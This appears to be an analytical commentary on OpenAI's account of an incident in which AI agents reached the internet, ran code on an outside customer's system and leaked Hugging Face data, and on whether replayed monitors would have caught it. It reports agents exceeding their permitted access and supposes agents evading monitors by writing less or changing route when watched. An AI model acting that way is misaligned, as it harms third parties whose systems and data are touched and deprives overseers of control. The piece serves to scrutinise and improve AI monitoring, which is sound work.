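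The Tribune quotes OpenAI's belief that responders would have had time to act "well before our models were able to access external services". This is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's own timeline. The first confirmed leak of Hugging Face's internal data came at 04:38 UTC on 11 July. An alert 30 hours earlier would have come late in the evening of 9 July, when agents had already been reaching the internet for almost two days. They had also run code on an outside customer's system that morning, about 44 hours before the leak. Unless the alert came much more than 30 hours before the leak, it would have followed some of the access it was supposed to prevent. OpenAI may be using a narrower definition of external services.

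Even if the timing is right, a replay is an easier test than real use. OpenAI knew what had happened when it built and adjusted the new monitors, so success on this incident doesn't show that they would catch an unfamiliar one. Live agents might also respond to being watched by writing less or choosing another route, which the recorded agents couldn't do. And because the replay covers only one incident, it can't show how many false alarms the same settings would produce on an ordinary day.

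The replay also leaves out the people who would have received the alert. OpenAI had alerts on 27 June and 5 July, and the breach still happened. A warning 30 hours ahead helps only if someone understands it and has the authority to stop the test.

The monitors detected the real breach on 20 September while the model was still running, and nobody had selected the case in advance, so it is better evidence than a replay. A replay also could not have revealed that the automatic stop failed that day, because a replay has no live run to stop. But one detected breach is little evidence of how many others the monitors miss. Outside testers could learn more by staging harmless escapes without warning the responders, then recording which escapes the responders caught and how long the agents kept running.
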